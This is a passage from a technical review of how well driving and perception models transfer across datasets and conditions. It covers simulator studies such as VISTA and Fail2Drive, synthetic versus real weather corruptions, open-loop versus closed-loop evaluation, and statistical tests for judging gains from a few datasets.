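| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 40.8 |
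| FRCNN, plain | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 52.4 |

Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, ranks fourth in both tests on the dataset it was trained on and first in both tests on a different dataset. The rank correlation between same-dataset and cross-dataset results, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.57 after training on CityPersons and 0.25 after training on Caltech. Both values are imprecise because they come from only seven or eight detectors, but they give little reason to expect a ranking on one dataset to hold on another.

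The detectors also differ in their backbone, the large network that extracts image features, but BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN use the same one and their order still reverses. BGCNet is better by 2.4 and 2.1 points when tested on the dataset it was trained on, and worse by 1.4 and 4.9 points when tested on another.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that general detectors transfer better than specialized ones. Their results mostly support this, but the advantage depends on the pair of datasets. When trained on CrowdHuman, a set of web images of crowds, and tested on CityPersons, the specialized detector CSP has a miss rate of 11.8%, lower than the 15.1% of the general detector Cascade R-CNN.

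Forecasting models also change rank between datasets. According to *STEP* (2025), FJMP and Wayformer are about equal on Argoverse 2, but FJMP does much worse on rounD, a set of German roundabouts filmed by drone. Among models trained only on Argoverse 2, ADAPT generally does best on rounD, but Wayformer tends to lead once training includes some rounD data. So the best choice of model depends on whether local data will be available.

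### Training on several datasets together

The obvious response to poor transfer is to combine datasets. In the map-view experiment by Diaz-Zapata and colleagues, one model trained on both datasets performs about as well on each as a model trained on that dataset alone. Training on both changes the vehicle scores by −0.80 to +1.52 points.

Combining datasets can also improve results on one of them. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports that adding its own scenes, filmed from the air, to nuScenes training data improves forecasts on nuScenes by up to 44%. But the combined training set is also larger. Adding the same number of extra nuScenes scenes instead would show how much of the improvement comes from variety and how much from quantity.

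The order of training can also matter. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on EuroCity Persons, a European driving dataset, and got a miss rate of 10.9% on CityPersons. Adding two large collections of non-driving and mixed images to the training data left the rate at 10.9%, but training on one of those collections and then on EuroCity Persons lowered it to 9.7%. The same sequence gave a miss rate of 2.5% on Caltech, compared with 6.2% for a detector trained on Caltech itself. A model trained on the target dataset is therefore not an upper limit on performance, and a closed-gap percentage above 100 can be genuine.

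Good scores on nuScenes and Woven Planet after joint training do not directly measure performance on a third dataset. The leave-one-dataset-out rotation used for tuning works here too. For each held-out dataset, one model is trained jointly on the remaining datasets with the intervention and another without it.

### Incompatible data as an explanation

One objection is that transfer failures come from incompatible labels or sensors and reveal nothing about what a model has learned. The car-size experiment partly supports this, since the KITTI-trained detector found most of the cars but lost points for inaccurate boxes. Two detectors could score very differently on that test and be equally good at detecting a car in time to brake.

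Joint training is one way to test whether two datasets contradict each other. If they did, a single model couldn't do well on both, and the map-view models do. But a network might avoid the contradiction by recognizing which dataset an image comes from and applying that dataset's rules. This is quite possible, because even people can tell datasets apart. In a survey of 78 people by Chakraborty and colleagues, 84% of answers on whether two images came from the same dataset were correct.

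Replacing the suspected cause with its true value is a stronger control. Wang and colleagues did this with box sizes and recovered 50.7 points on Waymo, which is much better evidence of the cause than a general drop in score. The same approach would work for steering. Researchers could fit a single scale factor between predicted and true angles on a few minutes of local driving. If that removed most of the error, the steering gear would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the problem would probably be the model's perception of the road.

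When testing an intervention, comparing against the baseline controls for part of the difference between datasets, because labelling differences that lower both models' scores equally don't change the transferred gain. A change of LiDAR can still reduce that gain when only the model with the intervention has a LiDAR branch. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. Someone studying what the network has learned about roads should correct for the sensor first, but an operator who plans to put the model on cars with a different LiDAR needs to know the uncorrected loss.

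## Changing one driving condition at a time

A model can fail on a new dataset for many reasons, because many conditions change at once. A controlled test changes one condition, such as the time of day, and keeps the rest fixed. Recorded data rarely allows this, because nobody can drive a street at noon and again at midnight in identical traffic. Researchers therefore use simulators, which can repeat a drive with one condition changed and also let the model steer. But a model may drive well in simulated snow and still fail in real snow, or the reverse.

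### Five factors in the VISTA simulator

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe each driving environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They count how many factors differ between training and test. A model trained on rural summer roads by day and tested on an urban summer road at night faces a two-factor change.

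The VISTA simulator starts from real recordings and re-renders the camera view as the simulated car leaves the recorded path. This makes the images more realistic than computer-drawn ones but gives less control over individual conditions. A day scene and a night scene presumably come from separate recordings, which may differ in more than the lighting.

Most of the models learned from 14 recordings of dry rural roads on summer days, with other cars present. All the models output steering and throttle. Some worked directly from the image, including a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to the others. Other versions of the ViT received features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large networks already trained on general images. Mallak and Maalouf kept these networks' weights fixed and trained only the driving part.

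Each test had 100 episodes, each lasting 200 simulator steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 frames per second. A model succeeded if it reached the end without a failure such as a collision or leaving the lane. Such short episodes can miss errors that build up slowly.

| Success (%) by number of changed factors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average over all changed environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
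| ViT | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| ViT with 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| ViT with DINO features | — | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| ViT with CLIP features | — | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| ViT with BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

Pretrained features help far more than the choice between a CNN and a ViT. But the BLIP-2 version takes about 2.4 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time, so its score probably depends on the simulator pausing while the model processes each image.

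Mallak and Maalouf describe the 16-frame models as more resilient to the first change. The 16-frame ViT loses only half a point after one change, but it already fails in 39% of episodes under its training conditions. It still scores below the single-frame ViT after that change.

### The most damaging changes

The next table gives the average drop in success across models, as a percentage of each model's score under its training conditions.

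| Change | Drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to fall | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Fall to spring | 84.6% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |

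Urban roads and darkness are the most damaging single changes for models trained in summer. The drop from fall to spring is much larger but harder to interpret, because the only fall model the paper describes was trained on a single recording, and lack of training data could explain part of the drop.

Changing the scene and the time together causes a slightly smaller average drop than changing either alone. The individual BLIP-2 scores show how this can happen. The model succeeds in 100% of episodes on rural roads by day, 92.1% on rural roads at night, 60.6% on urban roads by day and 84.8% on urban roads at night. If the two losses simply added up, the last figure would be 52.7%. The difference is the interaction:

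interaction = urban night − urban day − rural night + rural day = 84.8 − 60.6 − 92.1 + 100 = 32.1 points.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes important edges visible again. The urban night recordings might instead show easier roads. Filming the same streets by day and night would distinguish between these explanations.

The mix of environments also explains why BLIP-2 seems to do as well after three changes as after one. Its three-change average comes from only three environments, including a snowy rural road where it scores 98.7%. Dry urban roads by day, where it scores about 60%, are included only in the one- and two-change averages. The averages therefore don't show that a third change is harmless.

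### What more varied training data buys

Mallak and Maalouf also trained the BLIP-2 version on two and three environments, adding rural roads at night and then urban roads by day. The table gives the success rates on summer roads, except in the last row, which is for a snowy road.

| Test environment | Rural day only | Plus rural night | Plus urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day, cars | 100 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
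| Urban, dry, day, cars | 60.6 | 70.1 | — |
| Urban, rain, day, cars | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Urban, rain, day, animals | 84.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 |
| Rural, dry, night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Rural, snow, day, cars | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

The paper highlights the rise in success from 60.6% to 70.1% on dry urban roads, but adding night driving also lowered success at night among animals by 5.4 points. The clearest improvement came from adding urban roads, which raised success on rainy urban roads by 13 to 14 points. This suggests that variety helps most when it includes the factor that will later change, while slightly lowering success elsewhere.

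The evidence that more data of the same kind helps is weaker than the abstract suggests. When all the recordings were from summer, going from 5 to 14 raised average success by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. The abstract reports a gain of 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%, but that compares 5 spring recordings with 14 summer ones.

A similar problem affects the claim that training in snow gives the best protection against single changes. The snow-trained ViT scored 97.95% after one change, compared with 65.5% for the summer-trained one. Only one environment in the paper's results table differs from the snowy training environment by a single factor, and it swaps cars for animals, whereas the summer-trained model's single-change tests included urban roads and darkness. Averaged over all changed environments, the snow-trained model scored slightly lower than the summer-trained one, at 50.9%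 against 52.4%.

### Random patch selection on two image backbones

The same simulator can test whether a robustness intervention helps across many conditions. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Drive Anywhere, a planner that uses BLIP-2 features. BLIP-2 represents each image patch as a list of numbers, but each list also contains information about the rest of the image. The lists overlap so much that 17 of 64 independent directions account for 90% of their variance. Mallak and colleagues argue that this repetition lets the driving network rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

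The intervention keeps a random half of the patches in each frame, in their original positions, and sets the rest to zero. The driving network sees a different half each time, so it can't depend on any particular patch. Computing fewer patches also makes the whole system 2.4 times faster.

The models were trained on dry rural roads on summer days and tested in 14 changed environments. The score is the share of an episode that the car drives before a failure, averaged over 100 episodes of about 20 seconds. Patch selection raised the average score from 84.2% to 90.4% and helped in all 14 environments. The gain averaged 3.4 percentage points on rural roads and 9.8 on urban roads. The two largest gains, 20 points with cars and 15 with animals, were on dry urban roads by day, where the baseline was weakest.

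Mallak and colleagues repeated the test with DINO as the backbone. They reported results only for the seven environments with animals, so the table compares the two backbones on those seven.

| Environments with animals | BLIP-2, without and with selection | Gain | DINO, without and with selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural (4) | 90.8, 94.3 | 3.5 | 82.5, 87.5 | 5.0 |
| Urban (3) | 74.3, 83.7 | 9.3 | 83.0, 84.0 | 1.0 |
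| All 7 | 83.7, 89.7 | 6.0 | 82.7, 86.0 | 3.3 |

The intervention helps with both backbones, which is good evidence that it isn't just correcting a quirk of BLIP-2. But the average gain with DINO is about half as large, and it comes mostly from rural roads instead of urban ones. Each backbone gains more where its baseline is weaker. A team trying to improve urban driving would judge the intervention very differently depending on its backbone.

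The 6.2-point headline gain is probably somewhat too high as well, because it belongs to the best of nine variants, judged on the same 14 environments. The nine variants average 87.7%, a gain of 3.5 points. Eight beat the baseline, but the ninth scored 4.7 points below it, and 10.2 points below another variant that keeps the same share of patches. Without repeated training runs, it isn't clear how much of that difference is chance.

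The team also drove a real car with the trained network, on a park road and in an underground garage. They report that it successfully followed lanes and avoided obstacles, but they don't report how many times the safety driver intervened or compare the network with the baseline. The test shows that the network can work outside the simulator, but it doesn't show that patch selection improves real driving. VISTA contains only about two hours of real driving, so the 14 environments cover a limited set of roads.

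### Familiar and altered routes in Fail2Drive

Changes in light or season leave the driver's task much the same. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) instead tests driving models on unfamiliar obstacles and situations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It contains 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair follow the same road with the same traffic settings, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other alters it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

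The study tested seven existing driving models, three times each with different seeds. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data completed nearly all the altered routes, so the routes are solvable.

| Success (%) | Familiar | Altered | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 11.5% |
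| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.7 | 1.8% |

When moved from familiar routes to altered ones, the seven learned models lose an average of 22.8% of their success rate, or 15 percentage points, and TransFuser++ replaces PlanT 2.0 as the best model.

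Some failures reveal shortcuts, which are cues that accompanied the right action in training but were not the reason for it. At construction sites, removing the traffic cones but leaving the large warning sign lowered PlanT's score from 100 to 0. Removing the sign lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0. PlanT also swerved around a harmless mailbox on the centre line, probably because it stood where CARLA usually puts a cone. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of runs.

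PlanT receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its failures, and an intervention that only cleans up blurred or foggy images wouldn't fix them. SimLingo uses a pretrained vision-language model and still dropped 24 points, so pretraining that helps with darkness and snow, as in the VISTA results, doesn't necessarily teach a planner to avoid an unfamiliar obstacle.

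Gerstenecker and colleagues divided the altered routes into four groups and scored the models by combining success with CARLA's driving score, which also reflects infractions. The four strongest models' scores fell by an average of 53.6% on routes that required new behaviour, 33.6% on those that required steering around unfamiliar obstacles, 7.2% on those that required braking for them, and about 4% on those where the right response was to ignore the change.

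The first figure shows that the models can't handle the situations in the new-behaviour group, but it doesn't isolate unfamiliar appearance as the cause of the drop. Three of the four situations pair an altered route with an ordinary road that has no obstacle. A fully blocked road, for example, differs from its familiar counterpart both in what the model sees and in what it has to do. Swapping a pedestrian for an animal isolates appearance better because the correct response stays the same.

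Fail2Drive compares finished models, not interventions, so measuring the gain from an intervention would require running one of these models with and without it on all the pairs. The paper claims only that robustness in CARLA is necessary for real-world robustness, not that it is sufficient.

### Artificial corruptions and real bad weather

The steering gains that Shen and colleagues reported came from artificially corrupted images. The evidence is mixed on whether such gains carry over to real weather.

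In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) added copies of the training images with textures taken from paintings, so that the detector would rely less on surface texture. They then measured average precision both on artificially corrupted street scenes from Cityscapes and on real weather from BDD100K. For the real-weather tests, they trained only on clear or daytime images.

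| Test images | Standard training | With painted copies | Gain | Share of damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 21% |
| Cityscapes, strongest artificial fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 42% |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 14% |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 12% |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 | — |

The intervention helps in every row, as Michaelis and colleagues emphasize, but the gains in real conditions are at most a fifth of the gain on the 15 corruptions. Part of the difference comes from the test images, since real rain lowered the standard detector's score by only 0.2 points and many of the "rainy" images show little more than wet roads. The last column therefore divides the gain by the damage the condition caused. By that measure, the results for snow and night are still weaker than for artificial corruptions,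 but the difference is smaller. Even this comparison isn't fully controlled, because the dataset changed along with the type of damage.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested models that label each pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, on 15 artificial corruptions and on ACDC, a dataset of real scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night. Models that scored well on the artificial corruptions generally scored well on ACDC, with a correlation of 0.759.

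| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models' scores in artificial snow have a correlation of 0.867 with their scores in real snow, so they account for about 75% of the variation between models in real snow. Scores in artificial fog account for only 12% of the variation in real fog. Scores in artificial frost predict performance in real fog better than scores in artificial fog do, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real condition it tests.

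Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing models. This is reasonable for a broad ranking, but it doesn't establish that gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real conditions. Stronger networks may do better on every kind of image, which alone would produce a high correlation between artificial and real results. An intervention could add five points on artificial fog and none on real fog without changing that correlation much. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison in nearly identical words, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

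Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) provide the most direct driving evidence in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They trained DAVE-2, a version of the Nvidia steering network, in the Udacity simulator, then trained it further on new roads with artificially altered images. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow.

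These are large gains in driving, but the weather was simulated too. The success rate in normal conditions also rose, from 64% to 78%, which suggests that the extra roads helped regardless of the image alterations. Training a second network further on the same roads with clean images would separate the two effects. The tests were also small. The reported rates fit a test on 14 roads, so the network went from succeeding on two roads in fog to eight. The largest gain, from 5% to 85% in dark conditions, probably has a misprint in the starting rate, because the paper lists seven failures before the extra training, which would make that rate 50%.

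The effect of a corruption also depends on the simulator. With artificial snow on the camera images, DAVE-2 completed 30% of the test drives in Udacity and 96% in another simulator, Donkey Car. With increased contrast, it completed 90% in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a separate network for each simulator, so these differences could come from either the network or the simulated world.

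To find out whether gains in artificial fog carry over to real fog, researchers could train a model with each of several interventions and compare its gains over the same baseline in both conditions. ACDC already has the real images needed to test pixel-labelling models. Testing a steering model would require real bad-weather drives with recorded steering angles.

### Open-loop error and closed-loop driving

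Even a gain measured in real fog may not mean better driving if the test is open-loop. In such a test, every image comes from the human driver's path, whatever the model predicted for the previous image. In closed-loop driving, an error moves the car off course, so the next image shows the road from the wrong position. Recorded human driving contains few such images, so the model may never have learned to recover.

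Errors in the same direction also add up, while errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For a small curvature error κ, the car's sideways drift after a distance d is roughly

drift = ½ × κ × d².

In a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 15, a constant steering-wheel error of 1 degree gives a curvature κ of about 0.00042 per metre. At 50 km/h, the car covers 69 metres in five seconds and drifts about 1 metre, enough to cross the line in a typical lane. Another model might be off by 2.5 degrees in every frame but stay almost on course because its errors alternate between left and right.

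| Error pattern | Mean absolute error | Mean accuracy | Drift after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 degree to the left | 1.0 | 100% | about 1 m |
| 2.5 degrees, alternating left and right | 2.5 | 83.3% | almost none |

The model with the better open-loop scores drives worse unless it detects and corrects its drift. Average error also gives every frame the same weight, although a mistake just before an obstacle matters more than one on an empty road.

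In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues compared the prediction error of driving networks with their driving performance in CARLA, and found that two models with the same error could differ greatly in how well they drove. Choosing better validation data and a better error measure made the open-loop results more informative, so the problem lies partly in how researchers test and not only in the use of recordings.

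Open-loop tests can also identify real faults. Earlier open-loop tests had shown that PlanT 2.0 was oversensitive to traffic cones, and Gerstenecker and colleagues saw the same fault when the model was driving. However, TransFuser++ sometimes misjudged which way a parked car was facing but still drove around it safely.

Shen and colleagues and Villarreal and colleagues measured all their reported steering gains open-loop, meaning that the network's predictions did not control the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues have published software that corrupts camera images while a network drives in a simulator. Researchers could use it to run a robust steering network and its baseline on the same roads, to test whether higher mean accuracy on corrupted images keeps the car in its lane for longer.

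## Judging a gain from only a few datasets

A measured gain would have been somewhat different if the researchers had tested on other scenes, trained from another seed or chosen other datasets. Each choice adds its own uncertainty, and sampling more scenes, seeds or datasets doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the other two.

| What could have been different | How to measure its effect | What reduces it |
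|---|---|---|
| Test scenes | resample the drives in the test set | more drives |
| Seed | train the same model again | more training runs |
| Datasets | compare the gains on different datasets | more datasets |

Villarreal and colleagues tested AutoJoin and its rivals on more than five million images, but each test picture appears in 127 versions. One is clean, 116 are corrupted, and ten are altered by attacks that use a network's own gradients to mislead it. If the team made every version of every picture, the five million images come from about 40,000 pictures in four datasets. More corrupted copies would make the scores on these pictures more precise, but they wouldn't show how the models perform on a fifth dataset.

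### Resampling whole drives

The usual measure of uncertainty for an average is its standard error,

SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores and n is how many there are. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

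The formula assumes independent scores, and scenes from one drive aren't independent. They share the weather, the light, the vehicle and often the street, so a planner that fails in one scene is more likely to fail in the next. If each drive supplies m scenes, and scores from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, then n scenes are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. NAVSIM's standard test has 12,146 scenes from 136 drives, or about 89 per drive. With a correlation of just 0.1, they would be worth about 1,240 independent scenes, and the usual formula would give an interval about three times too narrow.

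Errors of this size do occur. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares the two calculations on tests of language models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error is 0.44 if the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 if the calculation accounts for shared passages.

Poh and colleagues avoided the problem in their geographic-split experiment with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data. They resampled whole drives instead of scenes. The procedure usually works like this:

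1. Draw as many drives as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each model's scores over all the scenes in the drawn drives.
3. Record the difference between the two averages.
4. Repeat this many times (2,000 in their case) and keep the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Both models have to be scored on the same sampled drives, because they tend to do poorly on the same scenes. If each model's average score has a standard error of 1 point and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1 point. It would be 1.41 points if the models were tested on unrelated scenes.

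For DiffusionDrive, the gap between original and geographic training is 6.01 points, with an interval from 4.65 to 7.58. The gap is clearly real on streets like these, but it could be about 1.5 points larger or smaller.

### Repeating the training

The interval doesn't include the effect of the training seed, because resampling the drives leaves the trained models unchanged. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF with three seeds on each training set. Pairing every run on one set with every run on the other gives nine versions of each gap. The table also includes their experiment that removed Pittsburgh from the training data.

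| Gap in PDM score | Average | 95% interval from drives | Range over nine seed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, geographic split | 6.01 | 4.65 to 7.58 | 5.39 to 6.55 |
| LTF, geographic split | 3.82 | 2.64 to 4.97 | 2.84 to 4.86 |
| DiffusionDrive, Pittsburgh removed | 10.8 | 7.7 to 15.0 | 9.9 to 12.3 |
| LTF, Pittsburgh removed | 10.6 | 7.7 to 13.6 | 5.4 to 14.8 |

The choice of drives matters more than the seed for DiffusionDrive, but the seed matters more for LTF without Pittsburgh. A team that trained each version of LTF once could have reported a gap of 5.4 or 14.8 points.

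The nine pairings come from only six training runs, so they aren't nine independent experiments, but they still allow a rough estimate of the noise. LTF's range of 2.02 points on the geographic split suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs, since three random values from a normal distribution span about 1.7 standard deviations on average. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. With one run per model, a gain of less than about 1.7 points could easily result from the choice of seed. Accounting for variation between seeds would widen LTF's interval on that split to roughly 2.3 to 5.3.

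DrivoR was trained only once on each training set, so its intervals account for variation between drives but not between training runs. The two steering papers have no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how many of the smaller leads would remain after retraining.

### An interval from four datasets

To estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of datasets, each dataset has to count as a single observation. For AutoJoin's leads over Shen's method in mean accuracy (MA) on unseen corruptions, the calculation takes five steps:

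1. The mean of the leads on SullyChen, A2D2, Honda and Waymo is (3.37 + 5.01 + 4.01 + 0.24) / 4 = 3.16.
2. The deviations from it are 0.21, 1.85, 0.85 and −2.92, and their squares add up to 12.72.
3. The standard deviation is √(12.72 / 3) = 2.06.
4. The standard error is 2.06 / √4 = 1.03.
5. For four observations, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × 1.03 = 3.28.

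The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.12 to 6.43. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because four values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

The next table repeats the calculation for other comparisons. The second row replaces AutoJoin on Waymo with AutoJoin-Fuse, the variant made for that dataset.

| Lead in MA, points | SullyChen | A2D2 | Honda | Waymo | Mean | 95% t-interval |
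|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, over Shen's method | 3.37 | 5.01 | 4.01 | 0.24 | 3.16 | −0.12 to 6.43 |
| Unseen, with Fuse on Waymo | 3.37 | 5.01 | 4.01 | 1.08 | 3.37 | 0.71 to 6.02 |
| Combined, over Shen's method | 10.93 | 11.72 | 0.17 | −2.93 | 4.97 | −6.88 to 16.83 |
| Unseen, over the baseline | 14.48 | 20.90 | 22.00 | 6.43 | 15.95 | 4.56 to 27.35 |

With four datasets, the confidence interval for AutoJoin's gain over the baseline excludes zero. The interval for its lead over Shen's method on unseen corruptions just includes zero, but excludes it when the Waymo variant is used. A 0.84-point difference on one dataset therefore determines whether the overall lead is statistically significant. On combined corruptions, the mean lead is larger, but the interval is much wider because the lead varies more across the four datasets. If the mean and spread stayed the same, it would take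 12 datasets to exclude zero.

These intervals assume that the leads are independent and roughly normally distributed, and that a point of MA means the same on every dataset. The last assumption is doubtful for Waymo, where the model predicts a scaled turning rate. The network also changed with the dataset, so it may account for part of the spread.

Above all, the calculation treats the four datasets as a random sample of the places and cars where someone might use the method, but they are hand-picked public recordings that include steering angles or a substitute for them. Three of the four come wholly or partly from California. If steering methods do unusually well on such recordings, the interval will be in the wrong place, and no formula can correct that. The interval is best read as a description of how much the four results disagree.

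### Counting wins

A simpler test ignores the size of each lead and counts only wins. AutoJoin beats Shen's method on unseen corruptions on all four datasets. If the methods were equally good, each dataset would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of four wins would be

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%.

The one-sided sign test looks only for evidence that AutoJoin is better. With four datasets it can't reach the customary 5% threshold, however large the leads are. If AutoJoin were equally likely to win or lose on each dataset, it would have a 3.1% chance of winning on five out of five. A two-sided test also counts five straight losses, which doubles the chance to 6.25%, so it needs six wins out of six. If AutoJoin loses on one dataset, even the one-sided test needs eight datasets in total.

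In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) examined the sign test and its alternatives. His central point is that the sample size for comparing classifiers across datasets is the number of datasets, not the number of test images. In his table of critical values for the two-sided sign test, five wins out of five count as significant, although the exact probability is 6.25%.

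For comparing two methods, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses more information than a count of wins. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the wins and the losses separately. In his example, tuning one setting of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets gives rank sums of 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at 5% if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the tuning helps.

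The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the relative sizes of the wins and losses. On combined corruptions, the differences between AutoJoin and Shen's method, ranked from smallest to largest, are Honda (1), Waymo (2), SullyChen (3) and A2D2 (4). AutoJoin loses only on Waymo, so the ranks sum to 8 for wins and 2 for losses. Three of the 16 possible patterns of wins and losses have a loss sum of 2 or less, which gives a one-sided probability of 19%. On unseen corruptions, AutoJoin wins on all four datasets, and the Wilcoxon test gives the same probability as the sign test, 1 in 16.

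Demšar is sceptical of the t-test used above. It requires scores that are comparable across datasets, one extreme dataset can distort it, and with few datasets it is impossible to check whether the differences are normally distributed. But he accepts averaging scores across closely related problems, such as medical databases on one disease from several institutions. Steering from a front camera is arguably such a case, at least if Waymo is excluded. He also assumes that the score on each dataset is reliable, which is hard to claim from a single training run.

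### Counting the datasets where a gain is established

Demšar's tests assess whether one method tends to beat another across datasets. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) instead estimate how many of the tested datasets the method is really better on, and identify which ones. Their analysis needs a p-value for each dataset, which is the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if the method were no better on that dataset.

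Counting the p-values below 0.05 too often overstates the number of datasets with a real gain. If two methods are equally good, about five of 100 datasets would pass by chance. Dror and colleagues simulated this case, and the count included at least one false gain in 96% of runs.

Their alternative sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and tests whether the gain is real on at least u datasets. The simplest version, based on the Bonferroni correction, computes

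p(u of N) = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value).

The count is the largest u for which this value and the values for all smaller u are at most 0.05. Suppose four datasets have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The formula gives 0.016 for u = 1, 0.045 for u = 2 and 0.06 for u = 3. The gain is therefore established on at least two datasets, although three have p-values below 0.05.

A second version, based on Fisher's method, combines the p-values from the u-th smallest upwards. It gives 0.037 for u = 3 in this example, so it establishes the gain on at least three datasets. When Dror and colleagues compared two grammar-analysis programs on seven types of English text, Fisher's count was five and the simple count was only two, because several weak results favoured the same program. Fisher's version doesn't show which five they are, and it requires independent results. In a simulation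 with correlated datasets and no real gains, it produced a false gain in 23% of runs, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version.

To identify which datasets show a significant gain, Dror and colleagues use the Holm procedure. For N datasets, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / N, the next with 0.05 / (N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. They applied it to a test much like a cross-dataset transfer table, in which models learned to classify reviews from one of four product categories and were tested on reviews from another. Ten of the 12 category pairs had p-values below 0.05, but only six passed the Holm procedure.

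Demšar also rejects counting significant wins, but for a different reason. If one method beat another on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin, it would have no significant wins despite overwhelming evidence that it was better. Both criticisms are right, because a cut-off at 0.05 can let through chance results when there are many datasets and can also discard weak results that would be convincing when combined.

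For driving research, the main advantage of Dror and colleagues' method is that it doesn't require a random sample of datasets, because its conclusion applies only to the datasets tested. The steering results can't be analysed this way yet, because neither paper reports the spread needed to calculate a p-value for each dataset.

### When the average hides a loss

A method can have a positive average gain even if it performs worse on some datasets. On combined corruptions, AutoJoin trailed Shen's method by 2.93 points on Waymo but led on the other three datasets by a total of 22.82 points. It could have trailed by 22 points on Waymo and still had the better average. An operator whose cars and roads resemble Waymo's would gain nothing from the large leads on SullyChen and A2D2.

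A confidence interval for the average has the same limitation. It describes the average over many datasets, whereas an operator wants to know about the next one. Under the same assumptions as before, the interval for a single new dataset is

mean ± 3.18 × s × √(1 + 1/4).

For unseen corruptions, this range is about −4.2 to 10.5 points. Even if AutoJoin is better on average, these four results are compatible with a clear loss on a fifth dataset.

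### Whether a significance test is worth running

With so few datasets, there is a good case for leaving out the overall test. The sign test can't reach significance with four datasets, and the result of the t-test can depend on one variant of one method. A nonsignificant result is also easy to misread as evidence that the method doesn't help.

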